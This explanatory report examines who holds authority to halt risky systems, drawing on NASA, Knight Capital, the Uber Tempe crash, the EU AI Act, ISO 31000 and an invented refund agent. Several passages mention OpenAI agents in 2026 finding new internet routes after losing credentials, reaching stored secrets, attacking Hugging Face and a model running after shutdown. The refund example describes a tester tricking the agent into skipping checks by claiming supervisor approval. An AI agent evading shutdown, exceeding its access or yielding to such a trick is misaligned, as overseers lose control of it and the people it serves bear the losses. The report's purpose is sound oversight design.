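The Board did not think that replacing Ham and her colleagues would solve the problem. It found that the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the safety requirements and the *waivers* that gave permission to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA's safety staff depended on the programme for their funding. One division chief in Houston represented the space centre, the programme and NASA headquarters in safety reviews, so he had to assess his own work independently.

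The Board recommended an independent technical authority to set the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It alone would grant waivers. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." One model was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, in which project managers cannot adjust a requirement without approval from the people responsible for it.

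NASA adopted a modified version. It now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) describes them as providing independent oversight of the agency's programmes. NASA's rules require a project manager to get their agreement before accepting a significant safety risk. If they refuse, the dispute goes up the hierarchy, ultimately to NASA's Administrator.

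An early test came in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and O'Connor, still its head of safety, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery before engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could have stayed on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but this time the objection reached the head of the agency, and he knew what risk he was accepting. The decision also showed that the Administrator could overrule the technical authorities when they tried to stop a launch, which left them with only a strong right to advise him.

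In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner as it carried two astronauts to the space station. After long arguments over whether the astronauts should return in it, NASA brought it back empty. Officials called the decision unanimous, according to The Space Review. Another thruster failed on the way down, and investigators later found that the loss of one more would have killed anyone on board.

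NASA made the cautious choice about Starliner, but the process was poor. According to the 2026 investigation described in The Space Review's *We failed them*, some participants felt they had to show the craft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Management meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case it decided the crew's return. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* mentions safety engineers being berated on muted microphones. NASA's outside safety panel found that "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" for a long time, panel member Charlie Precourt said in remarks carried by Gizmodo. The panel blamed this partly on NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a serious close call, and it now wants NASA to require prompt declarations, according to NASA's summary of the panel's 2025 report.

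These accounts rely largely on people's memories of a bitter dispute, and nobody knows how the debate would have gone without technical authorities. Still, they suggest that an independent office alone is not enough to keep the burden of proof from shifting. NASA also needed an event, such as declaring a mishap, that made clear to everyone who was now in charge.

### A name without criteria

An organisation can find such gaps before an accident by testing its rules on imaginary cases. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) did this with 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia. Poudyal wrote 15 scenarios in five groups, each of which took one activity, such as student assessment, through three rising levels of AI autonomy. AI first helps a person, then carries out a task that a person has delegated, and finally acts largely on its own. Testing every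 scenario at every university gave 75 cases.

For each case, Poudyal scored the documents from 0 to 3 on six questions, including whether they recognise the situation, who decides, what steps an affected person can take and whether the necessary safeguards exist. He did not average the scores, because a clear statement of principle cannot make up for having nobody authorised to decide. He fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules before he began.

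| Level | Cases with a complete route to a decision | Cases without one |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps a person | 16 | 9 |
| AI carries out a delegated task | 4 | 21 |
| AI acts largely on its own | 0 | 25 |

Five of the 55 cases without a complete route were near misses. The other 50 had an authority gap, and in each the documents named a role, such as a lecturer or committee, but did not give it adequate criteria or a procedure for deciding. Thirty of the 50 had no other serious fault. Poudyal found no direct contradictions between documents. The universities mostly agreed on principles but had not worked out who would apply them to an unfamiliar case, such as an AI system that represents a student in an appeal.

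One person did all the scoring, and he saw only public documents. A university may have internal procedures, or staff who would resolve the matter by phone. The scoring is also deliberately strict, since a case fails if a role is named only in general terms. The figure of 50 in 75 therefore measures how complete these universities' public rules are. It isn't an estimate for AI companies, because they deal with systems they built themselves, and the largest have published safety frameworks that name decision-makers for some releases.

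Rules written for AI as a tool may name the right people for that use but become vague once the system acts for itself. This matters for the most capable companies, which have moved furthest toward such systems. An AI company could take an event like OpenAI's port sweep of 27 June 2026 and check whether its own documents specify who may stop the run, on what grounds and by what procedure, and who reviews the decision. Poudyal regards those four elements as the minimum. OpenAI's account of that day leaves these questions open.

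Even after an incident, public bodies may be unable to say which unit was responsible for it. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) calls this a *governance vacuum*. IT, security, legal and procurement units each have a formal mandate, but none of these mandates covers a front-line employee's use of an AI tool. No unit is therefore accountable when something goes wrong, and investigators may be unable to establish where the incident began. The paper found that none of the five widely used security and AI frameworks it checked dealt with the vacuum in enough practical detail for government. Its typology comes from a literature review, so it explains how such a vacuum can arise but not how common it is.

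Kasneci and Kasneci, who described "fictional human oversight", propose making one person responsible for a system's safety from start to finish and setting concrete thresholds for halting a release. They also suggest testing whether reviewers have real power, either by planting errors and counting how many they catch or by checking whether a reviewer's objection has ever changed an outcome. Their perspective piece offers no data on whether these measures work. But the tests need few resources, and a reviewer whose objections have never changed anything probably has only the right to advise, even if her job description gives her more authority.

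### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, called the *deployer*. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

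Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. They must also inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. These duties fall on the organisation, and the Act doesn't specify which employee decides that the reason is good enough or who may lift the suspension. A hospital could formally comply with Article 26 by naming an overseer and still leave her unsure whether she may switch off a tool that a whole department relies on.

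Article 14 reverses the default for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it, so if they do nothing, the match has no consequences for the person identified. The law allows some exceptions in policing and border control.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus*, an amending law the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Neither article would normally cover an AI company's internal test of a new model, so OpenAI's staff could not have learned from them who could stop ExploitGym.

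The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. It applies to companies whose models pose *systemic risks*, roughly risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It asks them to allocate four roles:

| Role in the code | Who might hold it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Supervising how the company manages the risks |
| Ownership | The head of research or of product | Managing the risks that their own work creates |
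| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Advising and checking the risk owners |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit | Checking independently that the arrangements work |

This is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends, with the board on top. The chief risk officer must not also run the business activities that create the risk, a separation that was one of the Columbia board's main demands. The code also asks companies to give each role enough staff, money, information and computing power.

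Ownership in the code corresponds to responsibility for a risk, while support and monitoring mostly correspond to a right to advise. The code does not require a company to give any of the four roles the right to stop a run at night or to approve its restart. It does commit companies to proceed with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, which places the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But companies make that judgement in planned assessments, and an alert can arrive between them. A company could therefore follow the code and still have an on-call engineer who doesn't know whether she may end an experiment.

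### Should everyone be able to stop the system?

One way to close the gap is to give everyone the right to stop the work. Toyota's factories are the best-known example. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. A 1992 Harvard Business School case study reported that workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant each pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

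Pulling the cord is easy because most pulls delay nothing, stops are usually short, and the worker does not have to prove anything before help arrives. Stopping an oil well or a long training run is a bigger decision, and people are much less willing to use their right to do it.

In the oil industry, the right to halt unsafe work is called *stop-work authority*. Everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it on 20 April 2010, when a pressure test indicated that the well was not sealed. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and carried on. The well blew out that night and killed 11 people. The right to stop work did not help because nobody was convinced there was a danger, though fear may also have played a part. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46% of those asked thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

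Airlines instruct pilots to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast or too high close to the ground. Pilots need nobody's permission to do this, and the criteria are in writing. Yet according to a 2017 study by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, pilots break off only about 3% of unstable approaches. Nearly all the others end in a safe landing, which teaches pilots to continue the next time. NASA had a similar problem before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Managers at times disregarded the "time-outs" that staff called for safety reasons, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

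Giving more people the right to stop an AI system helps less than one might expect. If ten people see a danger and each has a 10% chance of stopping the system, the chance that at least one does is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If each has a 3% chance, it is 26%. Both figures assume that people decide independently, but experiments in which smoke entered a room suggest that people are less likely to act when those around them do nothing.

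However, the number of false stops grows with each person who has the right to stop a system. Suppose 1,000 employees can halt a company's main training run, and each does so needlessly once in ten years. That makes 100 needless stops a year, or about two a week. This is a nuisance if each stop lasts an hour, but if restarting takes a day, the run stands still for more than a quarter of the year. The most anxious employee also decides for everyone else when to stop, and managers who tire of the interruptions will find ways to discourage all stops, including justified ones.

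Giving the decision to one named person avoids most of these problems. She can weigh the consequences, apply the same standard each time and answer for the result. But she may be asleep, far removed from the evidence, as Aldrich was in 1986, or under pressure to meet a deadline. Anyone who wants the system to keep running also needs to persuade only her.

American offshore rules, in force since 2013, combine the two arrangements. Any worker may stop work that creates an imminent danger, and everyone else must comply at once. Work can restart only when the person responsible for the whole rig, whom the company must identify in advance, decides that the danger has passed. That person must record the decision in writing.

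An AI company could adopt the same division, with limits on who can stop what. Anyone working on an experiment could pause it for an hour, but only a few trained people could halt a major training run or a service that customers depend on. A named person outside the project would approve every restart, after asking the people who stopped the work what they had seen. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts already covers part of this arrangement.

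The pilots' record suggests that few employees would use even this right unless pausing were routine. At Toyota it happens many times a shift. Other companies can make it routine by running drills and by thanking people whose alarms turn out to be false. They can also count how often employees pause the system. If a thousand people have had the right for a year and nobody has used it, they probably don't believe they have it.

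## Stopping a system in the time available

An employee who has the right to stop a system, and is willing to use it, can still be too late. She succeeds only if

*time to detect + triage + escalate + decide + execute < decision window*

Detecting here means a person noticing the warning, because the decision window starts when the warning is given. Executing ends when the system's effects end, which may be well after somebody presses a button. For example, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about two seconds of full braking to stop, and an AI company may need days to find every copy of a model it wants to switch off.

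Saving a minute helps equally at any step, but some steps can be shortened much more than others. A computer can block an order in a fraction of a second. A person needs about a second to react to an alarm she expects, minutes to understand one she doesn't, and often hours to reach a superior. A company that has a day to stop a system can try to speed up every step, but one that has only a minute must remove steps, usually escalation first and then the human decision. A company can also give itself more time, for example by sending a software update to only 1% of customers on the first day.

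In many cases, harm grows for as long as the system runs, so every minute of delay adds to it and there is no single deadline for intervening.

### Four ways to stop a system

The time that execution takes, and what it achieves, depend on the override mechanism.

| Mechanism | What it does | What may keep running | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the system where it is, with its memory intact | Programs it has already started on other machines | Work that cannot wait |
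| Full shutdown | Ends the system's processes | Copies that nobody knew about | Half-finished tasks, services that depend on the system, and evidence held in its memory |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | Anything that has already left the system, such as emails or payments | Useful changes made since then |
| Withdrawal of permissions | Cancels the system's passwords and access rights | The system itself, which may find another way in | Other programs that use the same passwords |

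OpenAI ran into two of these limits in July 2026. Agents found new routes to the internet after the company had revoked their credentials, and one version of a model kept running after the shutdown.

When an agent behaves strangely, it usually makes sense to withdraw its permissions and pause it first. This quickly limits the damage and preserves the evidence, and people can decide afterwards whether to shut it down fully. A rollback is the riskiest choice while nobody understands the fault, because the earlier version may contain it too.

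### Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the morning of 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm with this order, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and no second person checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once the customer's request was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter it relied on to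 do this and did not retest the function.

At 8:01 am, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about a router error, described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so nobody was responsible for acting on them. The SEC rightly considers them a missed opportunity to fix the fault, but the wording might have reassured an employee who read one, because it said that an unused function was disabled.

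When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending new orders to fill them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. Senior staff saw almost at once that a large position was building in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

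Knight therefore detected the problem early in the 45 minutes that followed. It had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made 4 million trades. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

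An automatic limit would have prevented most of Knight's loss. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning, and lost roughly 7 cents on each dollar. The table assumes that the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes and that smaller positions would have lost money at the same rate.

| Limit at which the router stops | Reached after | Loss | Saved |
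|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $0.1 million | almost $460 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million | $453 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million | $425 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million | $391 million |

The real growth was probably slower at first and faster after the failed repair, so the router would have reached these limits somewhat later. But even the loosest limit would have saved 85% of the money. To save as much, a person would have had to understand the problem, get permission and cut off the router in under seven minutes.

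The SEC's market access rule, which had applied to Knight since 2011, already required such a limit. Brokers must have controls that block orders once the firm exceeds a preset capital threshold, and that block erroneous orders, including duplicates. They must also document the controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them annually. Under the rule, people can choose the threshold without time pressure, and a machine then enforces it before each order goes out. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened.

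Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had one for some strategies.

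### The Uber crash in Tempe

Knight's staff could see the problem but had no quick way to stop it. The operator of an Uber test car in 2018 had a brake pedal within reach, but the warning came too late to be of use.

On the evening of 18 March, a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last seconds before the collision.

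The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay braking for one second, so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over. But it did not alert the operator until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

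Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a legitimate concern, but the design depended on the operator stepping in during the one-second delay, and she did not know the delay had started.

Removing only the alarm's delay would hardly have helped. If the operator had heard the alarm 1.2 seconds before impact and needed one second to react, she would have braked for a fifth of a second. Only the software was fast enough at that stage, and Uber did not let it brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. A warning would have had to come earlier to be useful to a person, perhaps when the software kept reclassifying an object ahead, and that would have caused many more alarms.

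The operator could also have seen Herzberg for herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had done too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber filmed her but rarely checked the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

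Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed top executives of Uber's self-driving unit to warn that the software was dangerous and the backup drivers lacked proper training, Efrati reports in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. The unit's head and several lawyers also received the email, according to Corbett (2018) in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. Miller wrote that in February a car had been "damaged nearly every other day", according to Sherman (2018) in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*. He recommended putting a second operator back in each car.

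It is unclear whether the executives rejected the email or had not yet dealt with it. Five days would have been enough to act on it. Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and it had 254 operators for 40 cars in Tempe, so it could have immediately put two in each car by running fewer cars. A second operator might have noticed Herzberg, or at least the first operator's phone. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car.

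### Who knows how long a stop would take?

In 2026, ISACA, an international association for people who work in IT audit, security, privacy and governance, asked people in its field how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Of more than 3,400 respondents worldwide, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take no more than an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer (ISACA, 2026).

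The European results, which ISACA published separately, are slightly worse. In that survey of 681 respondents, conducted between 6 and 22 February, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour.

Individuals gave these answers, so they do not show that 59% of European organisations cannot stop their systems. A privacy specialist may not know the answer when a colleague in operations does. But an incident can start with the privacy specialist, who would then have to find that colleague. The 21% may be too high, because respondents gave an estimate and ISACA did not ask them to test it. Half an hour is also a long time for some systems, and at Knight it would have cost about $300 million.

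Many organisations may not have a documented process for shutting down AI. In the full version of the poll, 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had one, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*.

### Measuring the time to stop

An organization can run a drill to find out whether it can stop a system in the time available. Someone plants a realistic warning where a real one would first appear, such as in the alert queue or a junior employee's inbox, and starts a clock. Observers record when a person opens the warning, when someone judges it serious, when it reaches a person with the authority to stop the system, when that person decides, and when the system's last effect ends. For an AI agent, this is when no copy of it is still sending commands. The drill can use a harmless agent so that a mistake does little harm.

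A team that can stop a system in ten minutes on a Tuesday morning may need three hours on a Sunday night, so the timing of drills matters. Staff should know that drills happen, but not when. If a real alarm arrives during a drill, someone must be able to tell staff immediately, or they may mistake it for part of the exercise.

A company has to compare the slowest results with the decision window, because the average can hide a failure. Suppose the window is 30 minutes and five drills take 12, 14, 15, 18 and 70 minutes. The average is 26 minutes, but one warning in five arrived too late. A few good results don't prove much either. A route that fails 25% of the time will still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time. It takes around 30 consecutive successes to be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 10%.

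Some results show that a route fails even if the clock looks good:

- The person on call has to ask who may stop the system.
- The only engineer who knows the procedure is on holiday.
- Everyone presses the right buttons, but a copy of the system keeps running.
- The system stops, and nobody can do its work by hand.

The last of these is easy to overlook if the drill ends when the system stops. A hospital that switches off an AI tool for sorting urgent cases still has patients arriving, and nurses who have relied on the tool for three years may sort them slowly. The drill should continue until people are doing the work safely without the system, and the company should record how long they can keep it up.

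OpenAI's response on 19 July 2026 would have failed such a drill, because agents reached stored secrets hours before anyone began to stop the test runs. A drill in the spring might have revealed that delay.

### When to take control and when to give it back

Drills measure how fast people can take over from a system, but not when they should. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of that decision for AI agents.

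Its starting point is that errors cluster. An agent that misunderstands a failing test may edit the wrong file and then draw further wrong conclusions from the result. In the model, each error therefore raises the expected rate of new ones for a while, and the effect fades with time. The technical name for this is a *Hawkes process*, and in a simple form the rate at time *t* is

*λ(t) = μ + Σ α · e^(−β(t − tₖ))*

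where μ is the normal rate, each past error at time *tₖ* adds α, and β determines how fast the addition fades.

In an invented example, an agent normally makes one error in ten hours (μ = 0.1 per hour). Each error raises the error rate by 0.5 per hour, and this increase halves every hour. Right after two errors in quick succession, the rate is 1.1 per hour, eleven times the normal one. If no more errors occur, it falls to about 0.2 per hour within three hours.

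In the model, a supervisor can let the agent work alone or take charge herself, with the AI as an assistant. While in charge, she also chooses how much effort to spend on checking, and more checking makes one error less likely to lead to the next. Her time and each handover cost money. In the example, she might take over when the rate passes 0.8 and hand back control when it falls below 0.3, after about two hours and 20 minutes without an error. The gap between the two thresholds keeps her from switching back and forth. Yan and colleagues train a program by trial and error to balance the costs and choose how readily to switch, rather than using fixed thresholds like these.

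In simulations, this program did better than either leaving the agent alone or keeping a person in charge throughout. It also did better than a similar program with no memory of past errors. Keeping a person in charge throughout produced the best and steadiest work but cost the most.

There is some evidence that real errors cluster as the model assumes. Yan and colleagues analysed recorded sessions of coding agents and a separate set of 950 test runs, and in both they predicted errors better when they accounted for earlier ones. They call this analysis exploratory, and the coding sessions used for checking contained only 52 errors. The simulations used synthetic data, so nobody knows yet whether the program would help a real supervisor.

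Yan and colleagues also assume in their model that the supervisor sees each error as soon as it happens. In the example, a supervisor who learns of the two errors an hour late has missed the most dangerous hour, and the agent may have made a third error she doesn't know about. They acknowledge that such delays could make sustained supervision more valuable than taking over in reaction to errors. This is a reason for a company with slow warnings to keep people in charge of risky work from the start.

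### Automatic stops and human decisions

If the decision window is too short for any person to act, the only alternative to an automatic stop is no stop at all. If people could act in time but more slowly, the company has to weigh the harm done during the delay against the harm of wrong stops. If a fault costs *D* per minute, a person needs *T* more minutes than a machine, and the machine makes *n* wrong stops costing *C* each for every right one, the automatic stop is worthwhile when *D × T* is greater than *n × C*. At Knight, acting ten minutes sooner would have saved about $100 million. If each wrong stop had cost $1 million in lost business, an automatic stop would have been worthwhile with up to about 100 wrong stops for each right one.

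Stopping a system unnecessarily can do serious harm. A car that brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there may cause the car behind to hit it. A broker that cuts off its router leaves customers unable to sell while prices fall. An automatic stop can also cause the event it is meant to contain. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the main share index fell by 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The rule closed the market on its first day, and three days later it closed the market again after less than half an hour of trading. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

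Automatic stops also need a condition that a machine can measure reliably, such as a spending limit, so they can't depend on judgements about an agent's aims. But a machine can pause the agent or withdraw its permissions within seconds of a particular action, and a person can then take an hour to work out why the agent acted that way and whether it may continue. The pause lengthens her decision window, and if it was a mistake, the company has lost an hour of the agent's work.

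A company can also change the system so that an unnecessary stop does less harm. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. It also reduced the cars' top speed in tests from 45 to 25 mph, which cuts the braking distance by more than two-thirds and makes sudden braking less dangerous. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. In its simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg, though Uber's engineers knew by then exactly what the software had to detect.

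Automatic stops also fail when people turn them off. The Volvo that hit Herzberg had factory-installed emergency braking, and tests by Volvo and an independent laboratory suggest that it might have prevented the crash or reduced the speed of impact. Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar might interfere with Uber's. After the crash, engineers at the two companies fixed this by changing the frequency of Uber's radars. They could have done that before the cars first drove on public roads, when no one had to make a split-second decision.

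## How ISO 31000 and related standards place decisions before release

A company can usually wait for a decision before a launch, because a product that nobody uses yet does little harm. There are exceptions, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test, but for most products the weeks before release are the easiest time to stop. The best-known guidance on using that time is ISO 31000, a 16-page standard on managing any kind of risk in any kind of organisation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes it.

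The current edition of ISO 31000 is the second, *Risk management* (2018). ISO confirmed it in 2023 but has since decided to revise it, and says the comment period on a draft of the third edition closed on 1 March 2026.

ISO 31000 is voluntary, and a company cannot get an accredited certificate for it. IAF's *Certification to ISO 31000:2009, Risk management* (2017), a resolution by the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, calls any certification to the first edition "a misuse of the standard". Companies can only compare their practice with the guidelines themselves or ask an auditor to do so.

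ISO advises top management to assign authority, responsibility and accountability at appropriate levels, and to name *risk owners*, people with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. It also advises organisations to establish who makes each type of decision, and where, when and how. A company that did this thoroughly would know who may stop each of its projects. But authority to "manage" a risk need not include the right to stop a project, so a company could name a risk owner who can only order more tests.

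### The process

ISO leaves most decisions about who does what to the organisation, so the third column below shows a typical arrangement.

| Step | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | What a warning can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and consultation, at every stage | Views of staff, customers and outside experts | Project leader, who chooses whom to ask | A fuller picture of the risks | Enter through anyone consulted |
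| Scope, context and criteria | Objectives, legal duties, appetite for risk | Top management | *Risk criteria*, the levels of risk against which people will judge results | Make the limits stricter |
| Identification | Tests, past incidents, staff knowledge | Assessment team | A list of risks | Add a risk to the list |
| Analysis | Likelihood, consequences, existing controls | Specialists | An estimate and its uncertainty | Change the estimate |
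| Evaluation | The estimate and the criteria | Risk owner | A decision on whether to do more | Reveal that a risk exceeds a limit |
| Treatment | Options and their costs | Risk owner | A plan, or a decision not to go on | Stop the project |
| Monitoring and review | Results from tests and use | People with that assigned duty | Changes to any earlier step | Reopen a decision |
| Recording and reporting | The decisions and the reasons for them | Risk owner, who chooses what to report | A record for leaders and directors | Reach people higher up |

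Stopping an activity is a normal result of this process. The first of ISO's seven treatment options is to avoid a risk "by deciding not to start or continue with the activity". The others are to take more risk to pursue an opportunity, remove the source of the risk, change its likelihood, change its consequences, share it with someone else, or knowingly keep it.

But a warning must first get through evaluation, which ISO says can lead to decisions such as doing nothing further, considering treatments, analysing the risk further, maintaining existing controls, or reconsidering the objectives. These examples do not include a halt. Further analysis is often sensible, but if it takes two weeks and the launch is in three days, somebody also has to postpone the launch.

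The ISO standards do not set any point when a project must wait. A company has to add its own *intervention points*, when a named person must decide whether the project continues. A *release gate* is an intervention point that a system must pass before people outside the development team may use it.

### A refund agent with limits and an owner

In this invented example, an online shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day. It is building an AI agent that will read each request, look up the order and pay refunds of up to €200 without human approval. The shop expects the agent to save it €3,000 a day.

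Before testing begins, the project leader consults the fraud team, a lawyer and the customer service staff. One clerk mentions that callers sometimes invent promises by her colleagues, so the testers add this to their list. Top management names Ines Fuchs, the head of payments, as risk owner and confirms in writing that she may postpone the launch without asking anybody. Her bonus does not depend on the launch date. Together they fix the risk criteria:

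| Measure | Launch | Launch only with further controls | Do not launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests where the agent pays a refund it should refuse | Up to 2% | 2% to 5% | Over 5% |
| Ordinary requests where it refuses a refund it should pay | Up to 1% | 1% to 3% | Over 3% |
| Possible loss in a day if customers shared a trick | Up to €2,000 | €2,000 to €10,000 | Over €10,000 |

The loss is given per day because the shop's accountants check refunds every morning, so a trick could work for about a day before anyone noticed. In the middle column, Fuchs decides which controls are enough. The last column gives a *stop rule*, a written condition that, once met, requires work to pause. Only the managing director, not Fuchs, can waive it, and the waiver must be in writing and give reasons.

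The testers run the agent on 1,000 old requests. It wrongly pays 14 of them (1.4%) and wrongly refuses 8 (0.8%), so it passes both tests. At 9 am on Monday, exactly three days before launch, a tester reports that the agent sometimes skips its check of the order if a customer claims that a supervisor has approved the refund. The trick worked in 12 of her 40 attempts.

The test leader passes this to Fuchs that morning, and the fraud team estimates the damage. If the trick spread on a shopping forum, perhaps 500 people a day would try it and ask for the maximum. At a 30% success rate, the shop would lose 500 × 0.3 × €200, or €30,000 a day. With only forty attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. But even at 18% the daily loss would be €18,000, well over the limit, so nobody has to wait for more testing.

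Fuchs goes through the treatments:

| Treatment | What the shop could do | Possible loss in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Postpone the launch | None |
| Remove the source | Have ordinary software check every order before a payment, which takes ten days to build and test | Close to none, if it works |
| Change the likelihood | Filter out messages that mention a supervisor, which might halve the success rate | €15,000 |
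| Change the consequences | Lower the maximum refund to €50 | €7,500 |
| Share the risk | Buy insurance that covers half the loss | €15,000 |
| Keep the risk | Launch as planned | €30,000 |

A programmer can lower the maximum refund in an hour, and the loss would then fall into the middle column. But ISO warns that a treatment can introduce new risks, and here a customer might claim €200 in four parts, which nobody has tested.

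At 3 pm on Tuesday, 30 hours after the warning and 42 hours before the planned launch, Fuchs postpones it by ten days so that programmers can add the software check. The agent may launch once the trick has failed 150 times in a row, which would make it fairly certain that the trick works less than 2% of the time. At a 2% success rate, the shop would lose €2,000 a day. The delay costs the shop about €30,000 in savings, as much as it could lose on a single bad day. Fuchs records the decision, her reasons and the launch condition, and sends a copy to the tester.

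The limits remain useful after launch. The shop can have software pause the agent when suspicious refunds reach €2,000 in a day, and Fuchs can report every pause to the directors. If customers find another trick, she already knows the maximum acceptable loss.

### The same warning without limits or an owner

Now suppose the shop has set no criteria and named no owner. The tester finds the same fault on the same Monday and tells her team leader. He points out that the agent got only 1.4% of ordinary payments wrong and asks how many real customers would try the trick, which she does not know.

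On Tuesday he forwards her report to the security team, which considers it a matter for the fraud team. The fraud team investigates losses, and so far there are none. On Wednesday the product manager enters the fault in the project's risk list as "medium", with the note "monitor after launch". The launch meeting that afternoon covers only the risks marked "high". The agent goes live at 9 am on Thursday.

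Four teams heard about the fault within three days, and nobody overruled the tester. This is still a risk-routing failure, because her warning did not reach anyone who knew they could postpone the launch.

The product manager could argue that he had followed ISO 31000. If no treatment is available, or none changes the risk enough, ISO advises the organisation to record the risk and keep it "under ongoing review", but does not say that the activity should pause in the meantime. On a more careful reading, avoiding the risk was always an option, and ISO also calls for further treatment when the remaining risk is unacceptable. But the shop had no criteria, so nobody there had decided what was unacceptable.

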